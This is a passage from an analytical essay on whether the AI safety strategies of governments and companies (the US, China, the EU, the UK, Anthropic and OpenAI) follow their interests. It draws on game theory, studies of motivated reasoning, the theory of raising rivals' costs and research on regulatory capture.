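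Serious arguments support this approach. An AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack could start anywhere, and governments have little reason to enforce rules they had no part in making. Countries without AI developers also need models that a foreign government can't switch off. The American ban in June made this risk concrete. Manthorpe reports in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that it caused a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI.

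The approach also suits China. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and American chip controls are the obvious example. A forum in which every country has a voice dilutes American influence. Open release builds on China's strength in open models, which it developed despite the controls. Xinhua counts more than 10 billion downloads of these models. Like Moonshot, China can spread its technology through computers that others own.

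China can also gain from AI by using good models widely, even without having the best one. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, called the country a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for technologies such as farm robots and drone delivery. A day later he urged other Asia-Pacific leaders to encourage "the broad application of AI" (Xi, 2026, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*).

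At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's official account, they could also continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. "Human control" could mean that a person must approve every strike by an autonomous weapon, or only that the state must be able to shut a system down. Until the two governments define it, neither has to do anything to comply. China's one-party government, which already censors chatbots, has its own reasons to want AI under control.

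Open release is hard to reconcile with this promise, because China cannot recall a model that foreigners have downloaded. China's October proposal to control exports of AI tools for creating malware would reduce the conflict. It would also put security ahead of one of China's strengths by restricting some of what its open-weight developers can release.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, aims for "human-centric and trustworthy" AI that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans some uses and sets duties for others according to their risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. They can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

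Europe has few leading AI companies but many customers. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who offers a model there, wherever the developer is based. A foreign company that wants those customers has to comply, and it may be cheaper to sell one version of its product worldwide than to maintain two. Other governments may then copy rules that their companies already follow. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". Strict rules on the largest models also burden Europe less than they would burden the United States, since most of the companies that must obey them are American.

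The EU also wants its own AI industry. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the European Commission set out to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. This ambition has repeatedly conflicted with the EU's efforts to regulate AI. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, when Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany hoped to catch up with American developers.

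In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Some will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rest from August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The EU therefore delayed using its greatest strength, partly to help an industry it mostly lacks. If this also counted as a match, because the EU has an interest in gaining that industry, then both strict and lenient rules would fit the claim that strategy follows interest, and the claim would predict nothing about Europe.

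Market power has also proved less useful than it looks. The EU negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, then lost that access within days because of the American ban. European law can set conditions for products sold in Europe, but it can't force another government to allow those sales.

### The United Kingdom

In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a worldwide commitment that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

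- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know the risks, because developers are open about them and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants countries to agree on these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The AI Security Institute, the state body that helped to test Kimi K3, will draft international standards for them, and he has offered its expertise to other countries. The best argument for this plan is that no country can check a foreign developer's claims without skilled testers, and few countries have any. The plan also gives Britain an important role, even though its only frontier developer, London-based Google DeepMind, belongs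 to an American company. Burnham has pitched Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), a role that is easier to claim because the country has little AI to sell.

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. That warning supports the case for more testing, and so for a larger institute, but it also limits what the institute can promise, because a developer could pass every available test and still be unsafe.

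The institute depends on companies' goodwill too. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A domestic law could require developers that sell in Britain to let the institute test their models. British governments have promised legislation on the most powerful models since 2024, but Burnham will seek international agreement first, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Waiting avoids a quarrel with American companies but leaves the institute, Britain's main asset in AI safety, weaker than it could be.

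Burnham also came to the subject late. Manthorpe found in the summer that AI was not a priority for Burnham. In June his predecessor had talked about a "third path" of backing British technology companies while keeping guardrails, in the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026). Burnham attributed his new urgency to faster progress than anyone had expected, a briefing from Britain's testing institute, and an attack on the work and pensions ministry that AI tools had probably assisted. The institute is an existing strength that may help explain why he proposed testing standards, but Britain had it all along, so it doesn't explain why he acted in November.

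### Whether the United States should race

Some Americans argue for leading in AI for reasons that go well beyond market share and technical standards. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reconstruct their argument in *The Manhattan Trap* before answering it. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. It also assumes that governments understand this and care above all about survival. On this view, the United States can't risk letting China build superintelligence first. The United States is well placed to win because it and its allies control most of the necessary chips, and a comfortable lead would leave time to make the system safe.

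The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024. That year, Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. AI companies also invoke the rivalry with China when they lobby.

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions but argue that they make a race self-defeating. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if China didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project or expected to win. But if China didn't understand the stakes, it wouldn't be racing, and an enormous project would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have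 time for safety.

Even if the United States got past this danger, its advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too quickly for anyone to catch up, which is when researchers would have the least time to learn how to control it. A perfectly controlled system could still let the few people in charge of it overthrow American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs for one country:

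| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the 0 assigned to holding back while the rival builds superintelligence. By the argument's own assumptions, that outcome threatens national survival. If it is worth −100 and the other numbers stay the same, a country should hold back only if it is at least about 93% sure that its rival will too. But if both sides racing is also worth −100, because it would probably end in war or loss of control, holding back is the better choice whenever there is any chance that the rival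 will do the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether racing is nearly as dangerous as being left behind.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead. A government that also weighed the risks of war and tyranny would hold back if they added more than ten percentage points to the danger of building.

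Verification is the weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's case. They expect inspectors to recognise a superintelligence project by its giant data centres and to tell it apart from civilian AI. Two years later, companies build their most capable models in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers. Developers also need less computation to train models than before, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that this would make control harder.

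Their reply also applies to only part of current American policy. They distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead, and the Action Plan is mostly about keeping a lead. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, a lead brings wealth and influence without putting rivals at the leader's mercy, so rivals have less reason to attack. But the closer American developers come to automating AI research, the harder it will be for China to tell the two goals apart.

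### Agreement among international bodies

International organisations with very different members have similar priorities for AI policy, which suggests that interests do not completely determine strategy. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports an analysis of 1,041 policy documents, covering a decade, from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and the G20. Turbov and colleagues at the University of Cambridge expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines, but found that they had arrived at similar priorities, such as holding algorithms accountable, protecting data, helping workers adapt and cooperating on security.

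International bodies use different methods to make AI decisions open to challenge. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who review a system before anyone uses it. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 prefers shared principles that each country applies in its own way. Turbov calls these arrangements functionally equivalent because people can examine and contest a decision under any of them.

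This is evidence against the claim that an actor's interests determine what it wants from AI policy. Interests may still influence how it pursues those goals. The four governments fit the same pattern, since they describe similar outcomes but choose different means, whether chip controls, open models, market rules or testing.

The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests. International bodies usually publish only what their members can accept, which favours broad aims over contested ones, and many countries belong to several of the nine bodies. Turbov attributes the convergence to shared problems rather than negotiation. But he notes that the G20 endorsed principles written in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so some of the agreement is copying. States may also make promises as a group that they would not act on alone.

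### National interest and commercial interest

A match between safety strategy and strengths means something different for a government than for a company. Citizens expect their government to put their security and prosperity first, so a British prime minister who ignored British strengths would be doing the job badly. A company's managers work for its owners, so when they say that a policy would make the public safer, they are making a claim about people they have no general duty to serve.

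Governments also have more reason than companies to take a catastrophe seriously. A company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, even if its model causes far greater damage, while a government has to deal with all the damage inside its borders. But a government has much less reason to count harm abroad. The American ban in June, for example, cut off foreign defenders along with foreign attackers. So a government's claim that its policy will make the whole world safer needs as much scrutiny as a company's claim that its policy will benefit the public.

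Commercial and national interests often conflict. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales for the sake of national security. Under the Manhattan Institute proposal, AI developers would get the antitrust exemption they want in exchange for releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests. This would give the country an alternative to Chinese models, but developers would have to compete with their own free models.

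Companies can also persuade a government to treat their interests as the nation's. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before release. According to Chatham House, the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Thirty days might be enough, and a shorter wait might help the United States stay ahead of China. But the companies would have wanted the shorter wait in any case, so officials can't use their support for it to judge how long good testing takes.

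## Why a safety strategy might fit its holder's interests

Developers and governments could end up with safety strategies that suit their interests for several reasons, most of which don't require anyone to lie. By mid-July 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all called in writing for outside testing of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers.

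*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. In that case, the fit between Amodei's safety strategy and Anthropic's interests would be deliberate. But Amodei could also have persuaded himself of his argument, founded the company with people who already agreed with him, built it to act on that argument, or proposed the measures he knows best. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

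### Strategic talk

An organisation may know that a safety argument is convenient and use it for that reason. Making the argument takes little effort, and officials are more likely to act on a warning about biological weapons than on a complaint about a competitor. The organisation can stress the true arguments that help it and leave out the rest, without saying anything false.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work. In a private email to Elon Musk in 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. According to the technology site VentureBeat, he added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI later published the email to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI.

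Sutskever saw openness partly as a way to attract researchers, a motive outsiders could not have learned from the public announcement. The email does not show that he was cynical about the mission. He also wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built.

### Motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, a person reaches a convenient conclusion by weighing evidence unevenly, often without noticing. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't believe whatever they like, because they want a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Their wishes influence which memories and rules of inference they use to justify the conclusion. They feel objective because they don't notice that they might have used different memories and rules.

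In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably knew as much about caffeine. In a later study, people with a reason to reject a piece of research rated its methods lower than other people did, but they still recognised which parts were strongest. Plausibility limited their bias, and such bias has more room when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is on most questions about future AI.

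Experiments that assign people a side at random show that arguing for a position can change what someone believes. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions where the organisers chose each team's side by lot. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were already more likely to believe factual statements that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor a tenfold larger reward for accurate answers noticeably reduced the effect. Debaters whose beliefs fit their assigned side also scored better, so sincerity may help an advocate.

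The effect was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation on those two measures and roughly a fifth of what laboratory studies had found. It would not by itself explain why some people consider open weights essential to safety and others consider them reckless. But the debaters had no lasting stake in their side, while employees of AI companies may defend their company's position for years and own shares in the company.

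Law students show a similar bias. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2019) found that the bias appeared within 40 minutes of giving students a side, and that reminding them that prediction calls for neutrality did not help. A revised version of the paper, Spamann (2024), describes an earlier experiment in which the bias disappeared when participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. This suggests that people in such disputes are biased partly because they don't look for arguments against their own side.

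People's judgment also depends on when they learn what they stand to gain. In the experiments reported in *Bribing the Self*, advisers recommended one of two investments and earned a commission that depended on their choice. They gave more biased advice if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments than if they learned about it afterwards. Founders and staff of AI companies almost always know their incentives before they look at new evidence about risk.

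Anthropic's decision in June to weaken Claude Fable 5's help for people building frontier models may reflect motivated reasoning. Anthropic's staff could sincerely believe that their safeguards justified hindering other developers while they continued building frontier models themselves.

### Selection, founding beliefs and specialised knowledge

People also choose where to work. Lawyers' predictions tend to favour their own clients, but Spamann notes that this is hard to interpret outside an experiment because lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Similarly, someone who thinks building frontier models is indefensible is unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and someone who thinks open weights are reckless is unlikely to join Mistral. Investors choose companies in a similar way.

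Suppose 200 of 1,000 safety researchers think a careful company should build frontier models, and the other 800 disagree. If such a company hires 100 people, all from the 200, its staff will unanimously hold a view that four-fifths of the field rejects, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. The staff's agreement adds very little evidence for the view, because the company would have found 100 supporters whether or not the view was correct.

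Amodei's career fits this explanation. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, he left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. He had this concern before Anthropic had any revenue to protect.

His departure also illustrates reverse causation, in which the argument comes first and the organisation acquires its models, money and computing power in order to act on it. Anthropic describes itself this way, as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway. On this account, the company's strategy fits its position because it sought that position to carry out the strategy.

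OpenAI began with a similar argument. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with a message Altman sent Musk in May 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI says its research led it to conclude in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. It sought capital because it planned to build AGI.

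On this timeline, OpenAI's revenue can't have produced its founders' original argument, but their ambition could have. Even before there is a company, a person who wants to build AGI has a motive to believe that somebody will build it anyway. Once the company exists, its revenue gives everyone in it a new reason not to reconsider that belief.

Specialised knowledge can lead people to favour safety strategies that fit their interests, even when money doesn't bias them. People understand the solutions they work on better than the alternatives, so they notice more ways to use their own. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and recommends testing standards. OpenAI tracks pretraining loss closely, and its chief scientist proposed a yardstick based on it. Specialists are often right, and the public would be worse off if they kept quiet about techniques they understood.

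Specialists also know where their methods fail. The institute warned that current safety methods have significant limitations, which an organisation interested only in selling tests would have had reason to play down. Specialists are usually weaker at comparing their own field with others. An expert on testing may know exactly what a test can detect but have little idea whether the same money would do more good in vaccine manufacturing.

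### What should happen when a position changes

The explanations make different predictions about an organisation whose position changes while its evidence stays the same. For example, a company that sells closed models might call open weights too dangerous. It might then fall far behind its competitors and start to earn most of its money by hosting open-weight models, while nobody learns anything new about the dangers.

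| Explanation | What should happen next |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic talk | The company defends open weights as soon as it can do so without embarrassment, though its private assessment of the danger stays the same |
| Motivated reasoning | The same people gradually come to find open weights safer and sincerely believe it, though some keep their old view |
| Selection | Individuals keep their views, and the company's position changes only as some leave and others replace them |
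| Reverse causation | The company keeps its argument and tries to regain its old position, or gives up the new business |
| Specialised knowledge | The argument stays the same while the staff do the same work, then shifts towards whatever they work on next |

An experiment helps to distinguish strategic talk from motivated reasoning. In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche (2016) had advisers recommend one of three gambles to a client who knew nothing about them. The riskiest gamble would suit very few people. More than half of the advisers who were offered a bonus for recommending it did so, compared with almost none of those who weren't.

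Chen and Gesche then removed the bonus and left the gambles unchanged. Of the advisers who had been offered the bonus, 30% recommended the riskiest gamble to a second client, compared with almost none of the others. Purely strategic advisers would have returned to impartial advice immediately. Those who had been offered the bonus were also nearly three times as likely to choose the riskiest gamble for themselves, which suggests that some had changed their view of it. Chen and Gesche think this happened because people don't want to see themselves as corruptible, and changing their advice once the money was gone would have shown that they were.

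When the experiment removed the incentive, recommendations of the riskiest gamble fell from more than half to 30%. The fall is consistent with strategic talk, and the remaining recommendations are consistent with self-deception. A company may therefore have adopted a safety argument for its commercial benefit even if it keeps making the argument after that benefit is gone. However, the experiment did not give advisers an opposite incentive. If a company's interests reversed, its staff would have a reason to want a different conclusion, so their beliefs might change faster than the advisers' did.

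Real cases are harder to classify than the table suggests. A quick reversal with no new evidence points to strategic talk. A slow one could come from motivated reasoning or from new staff, and to tell which, outsiders need to know whether the same individuals changed their minds. An argument that never changes fits reverse causation, but it also fits a company that is following the evidence. A company's position and the evidence about risk often change together. When Anthropic trained a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, it gained a valuable product and a new reason for alarm at the same time.

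### Bootleggers and Baptists

A policy can also attract sincere and self-interested supporters at once. The economist Bruce Yandle described how this works in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. He had joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that he would succeed in removing them.

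His name for the theory comes from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking, which gives politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they profit when their legal competitors close for a day. The law can pass even if the two groups never speak to each other.

In AI policy, people who fear a catastrophe often favour the same rule as companies that would profit from it. Officials worried about military uses of AI support chip controls, and so does Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would get fewer chips. Independent researchers support open weights because they want to inspect models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips to run those models, supports open weights too. Unlike in Yandle's story, one organisation can contain both groups. An AI company may have researchers who would support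 a testing law even if it ruined the company, and investors who support the law because they don't expect it to do so.

The respectable argument also has to suit the government of the day. *Bootleggers & Baptists*, a 2018 review of the theory by another regulatory economist, found that the kind of public-interest argument that succeeds varies greatly between administrations. This may help explain why both sides of the debate over open weights have told Washington that their policy would protect America's lead over China.

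Bootleggers' support for a law that closes bars on Sundays is no reason to reject it, because its effect on harm from drinking doesn't depend on who supports it. But a sincere Baptist would be glad to see the police arrest bootleggers too, while the bootleggers want a law that closes the bars and leaves bootleggers alone. The equivalent question for an AI company is whether it supports enforcement against itself, including rules that would stop its next model.

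### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that it must also obey if the rule raises its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors close. Predatory pricing is expensive at first and may never pay off. Raising competitors' costs can pay immediately, because the competitors then produce less and the large company can charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

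In their model, a measure is profitable for a dominant company if it raises the price the company can charge for its current output by more than it raises the company's average cost. For example, a rule might make each unit more expensive for smaller competitors to produce, which lets the dominant company charge 50 cents more without losing sales. If its own average cost rises by 10 cents, it gains 40 cents a unit, or $40 million on 100 million units. The gain is larger when customers have few alternatives, because they keep buying as the price rises.

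Safety tests often cost a developer about the same however much it sells. Fixed costs like these affect competition mainly by driving small companies out of a market or discouraging them from entering. *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) extended the theory of raising rivals' costs to fixed costs, after earlier work had concentrated on costs that rise with output.

Consider a rule that requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on testing.

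| | Large developer | Small developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of testing | $20 million | $20 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.1% | 40% |

If the small developer had been making a profit of $10 million a year, it would now lose $10 million and probably close. If all its customers then moved to the large developer, they would bring their $50 million with them. If half of that were left after the cost of serving them, the large developer would gain $25 million and pay $20 million for testing, so the rule would leave it $5 million better off. If ten such competitors closed, it would be $230 million better off. The gain would be the same whether the large developer supported the rule to make money or because it feared for humanity.

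The model leaves out the main reason for a safety rule. Salop and Scheffman count only the effects on companies and their customers, so most measures that raise costs and prices would count as harmful. But a test that prevents a pandemic mostly benefits people who never bought the product. A rule can therefore shut out competitors and still be worth having, although one that provides the same protection without shutting them out would be better.

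Exempting small developers is the obvious way to do this. Kahn reports that in August, Amodei responded to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker by writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Anthropic's framework has a $500 million revenue threshold, so the small developer in the example would pay nothing unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research. A company just over the revenue threshold would spend 4% of its revenue on the tests, which is 40 times the large developer's share but unlikely to put it out of business.

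Kahn replies to Sacks that large restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison works for modest rules but applies less well to the AI frontier, where a new competitor needs billions of dollars before paying for any testing, and losing one challenger could matter much more.

### Whether only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier

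Some critics think the motives of founders and staff hardly matter, because competition for capital determines which companies survive. Frontier models require enormous computing power, which investors and cloud companies provide because they expect a return. A developer that gives up profit for safety will attract less money, train weaker models and fall behind one that doesn't. The companies still at the frontier will therefore be those that maximise profit, or behave as if they did, even if everyone inside them is sincere. They will support safety measures when these are cheap or popular and drop them when they threaten growth.

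The critics' best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not keep the company running without the staff Microsoft had offered to hire and the computing power it was ready to withhold.

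The companies' defenders reply that some developers adopted unusual structures to resist this pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. It also created a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect some of those directors. OpenAI began under the control of a nonprofit, but its history shows that such structures can weaken. Musk sued Altman and Greg Brockman over a restructuring that ended the nonprofit board's sole control of the for-profit business (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

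The other reply is that developers sometimes make choices that could hurt their business. In 2026 Anthropic risked its business with the Pentagon rather than drop limits on how the military could use its models. A company that cared only about growth might have given in. Critics answer that the refusal also made customers and recruits admire Anthropic. That may be true, but if every sacrifice is counted as marketing, no action could be evidence against the theory that self-interest explains a company's safety strategy.

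The argument about capital is also weaker than its supporters suggest, because a company can earn less than it could and still survive if its returns are acceptable to investors. A developer with a popular product and scarce talent can afford some caution, and investors may accept it if they expect an accident to be expensive. The room for caution shrinks when several companies have nearly equal models and need new money at the same time. Competition for capital therefore limits how much safety a company can pay for on its own, which is a good reason for laws that apply to all of them, but companies can still make different choices within that limit.

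### Why an argument's origin still matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was a poor reason to believe in the structure, but the structure explained how benzene behaved, and other chemists could test it. All five explanations likewise describe how someone came to hold or state a view about AI, so none of them can show that the view is false.

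An argument that serves its maker's interests can be judged on its merits only as far as outsiders can check it. Anthropic stands to gain if regulators reject OpenAI's metric, but anyone can follow Jared Kaplan's objection that a model with a better pretraining loss may be less capable overall. When Anthropic redacts evidence about its own research because publication would help other developers, outsiders have to take its word. They then have to judge how likely the company would be to say the same thing if it weren't true, which depends on its motives and habits.

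How much to trust a developer's safety claims also depends on which explanation is correct. A developer that is speaking strategically may hide inconvenient test results. One engaged in motivated reasoning will probably report the results honestly but interpret them too favorably, so its raw data deserve more trust than its conclusions. If employees joined or stayed because they already agreed with the strategy, the tenth employee's agreement adds little evidence to the first's. A specialist's claims deserve extra trust within the specialty and ordinary caution elsewhere.

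Even sound arguments can mislead when interested parties decide which ones get made. AI companies can pay many people to look for good reasons to support their strategies, while the research and campaign groups that favour a moratorium have far less money to do the same. An official who accepted only valid arguments could still end up with a lopsided view, because nobody had paid to find other valid ones.

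## Evidence for and against the claim that safety arguments follow interests

Researchers have studied who influences AI policy, what evidence companies give to officials and which words companies use. The main studies don't measure how often an organisation changes its safety argument when its interests change, so they are only indirect evidence for or against the claim. The histories of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk are more direct evidence, because all four have changed course at least once and left a dated public record.

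### Interviews with policy experts

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying that produces a good law does not count as capture.

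Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is some evidence against the suspicion that AI companies mainly promote safety rules to shut out rivals, though there were few such rules to promote in early 2024.

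The interviewees disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that only their competitors would have to spend more. The same staffer said companies often support academics who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This selection would fill a debate with arguments that suit the companies, even though everyone making them believes them.

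Experts brought up agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. But the interviewer had shown them a table of kinds of influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Seventeen people, chosen partly because they were easy to reach, can explain how influence works but can't establish how common it is. Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. If those reports are right, anyone who studies only public statements will miss some cases in which companies put their own interests first.

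In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) described the industry's control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

### What companies submit to officials

A company could gain influence by giving officials more technical evidence than anyone else can produce or check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates and very short ones. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

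Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate of businesses.

About half of the comments from businesses cited the business itself, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Thirty-eight commenters, including advocacy groups, universities and companies, produced 55% of all self-citations. Of the research papers that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures come from Tran and colleagues, and they contradict a statement in the same paper that businesses refer to their own research most often.

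The study does not record what each comment argued for, so it cannot show whether the arguments followed interests. Tran and colleagues think businesses cited few sources because they rely on their status and experience. Businesses could also have cited few sources because they were describing their own products, about which nobody else had published anything. In both cases, officials would find it hard to check the businesses' claims.

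Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the arguments themselves, including those that companies sent to the White House in March 2025 as it prepared its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, partly for national security reasons. Anthropic cited the rivalry with China in asking for faster construction of energy supplies, and wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

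The three companies started from the same premise but made different requests, most of which would have helped the company making them, as one would expect if interests guide arguments. However, Abiri selected these quotations to support a legal argument and did not classify every submission. The White House had also announced that it wanted to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so almost any company hoping to persuade it would have written about China, whether or not it believed its own argument.

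### Safety work as a reason not to regulate

Safety research can work as its developers promise and still help them avoid regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between escaping an existing law and obtaining a more favourable one. They class encryption as a way to escape existing law, because a company can use it to argue that data-protection rules do not cover its data. They class open-source releases, safety tests and alignment techniques as ways to obtain more favourable law.

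Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts some of it. OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 2024 both called the science of testing AI "nascent". Amodei gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", in a letter about California's SB 1047. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic also presented their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which tests are treated as good enough for self-regulation but always in need of more research before they become law. A developer could honestly hold both views, since a company can correct its own policy much faster than a legislature can correct a statute.

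Yew and Judge do not test anyone's intentions, and they say they are not arguing that the safety techniques fail. They also collected examples that fit their framework without looking for ones that might count against it. Anthropic later provided a possible counterexample when it asked in June 2026 for mandatory tests and a government power to block models, although it could have kept saying that the science was too young. But Anthropic had built up its own testing by then, so binding rules would have required less new work from it than in 2024.

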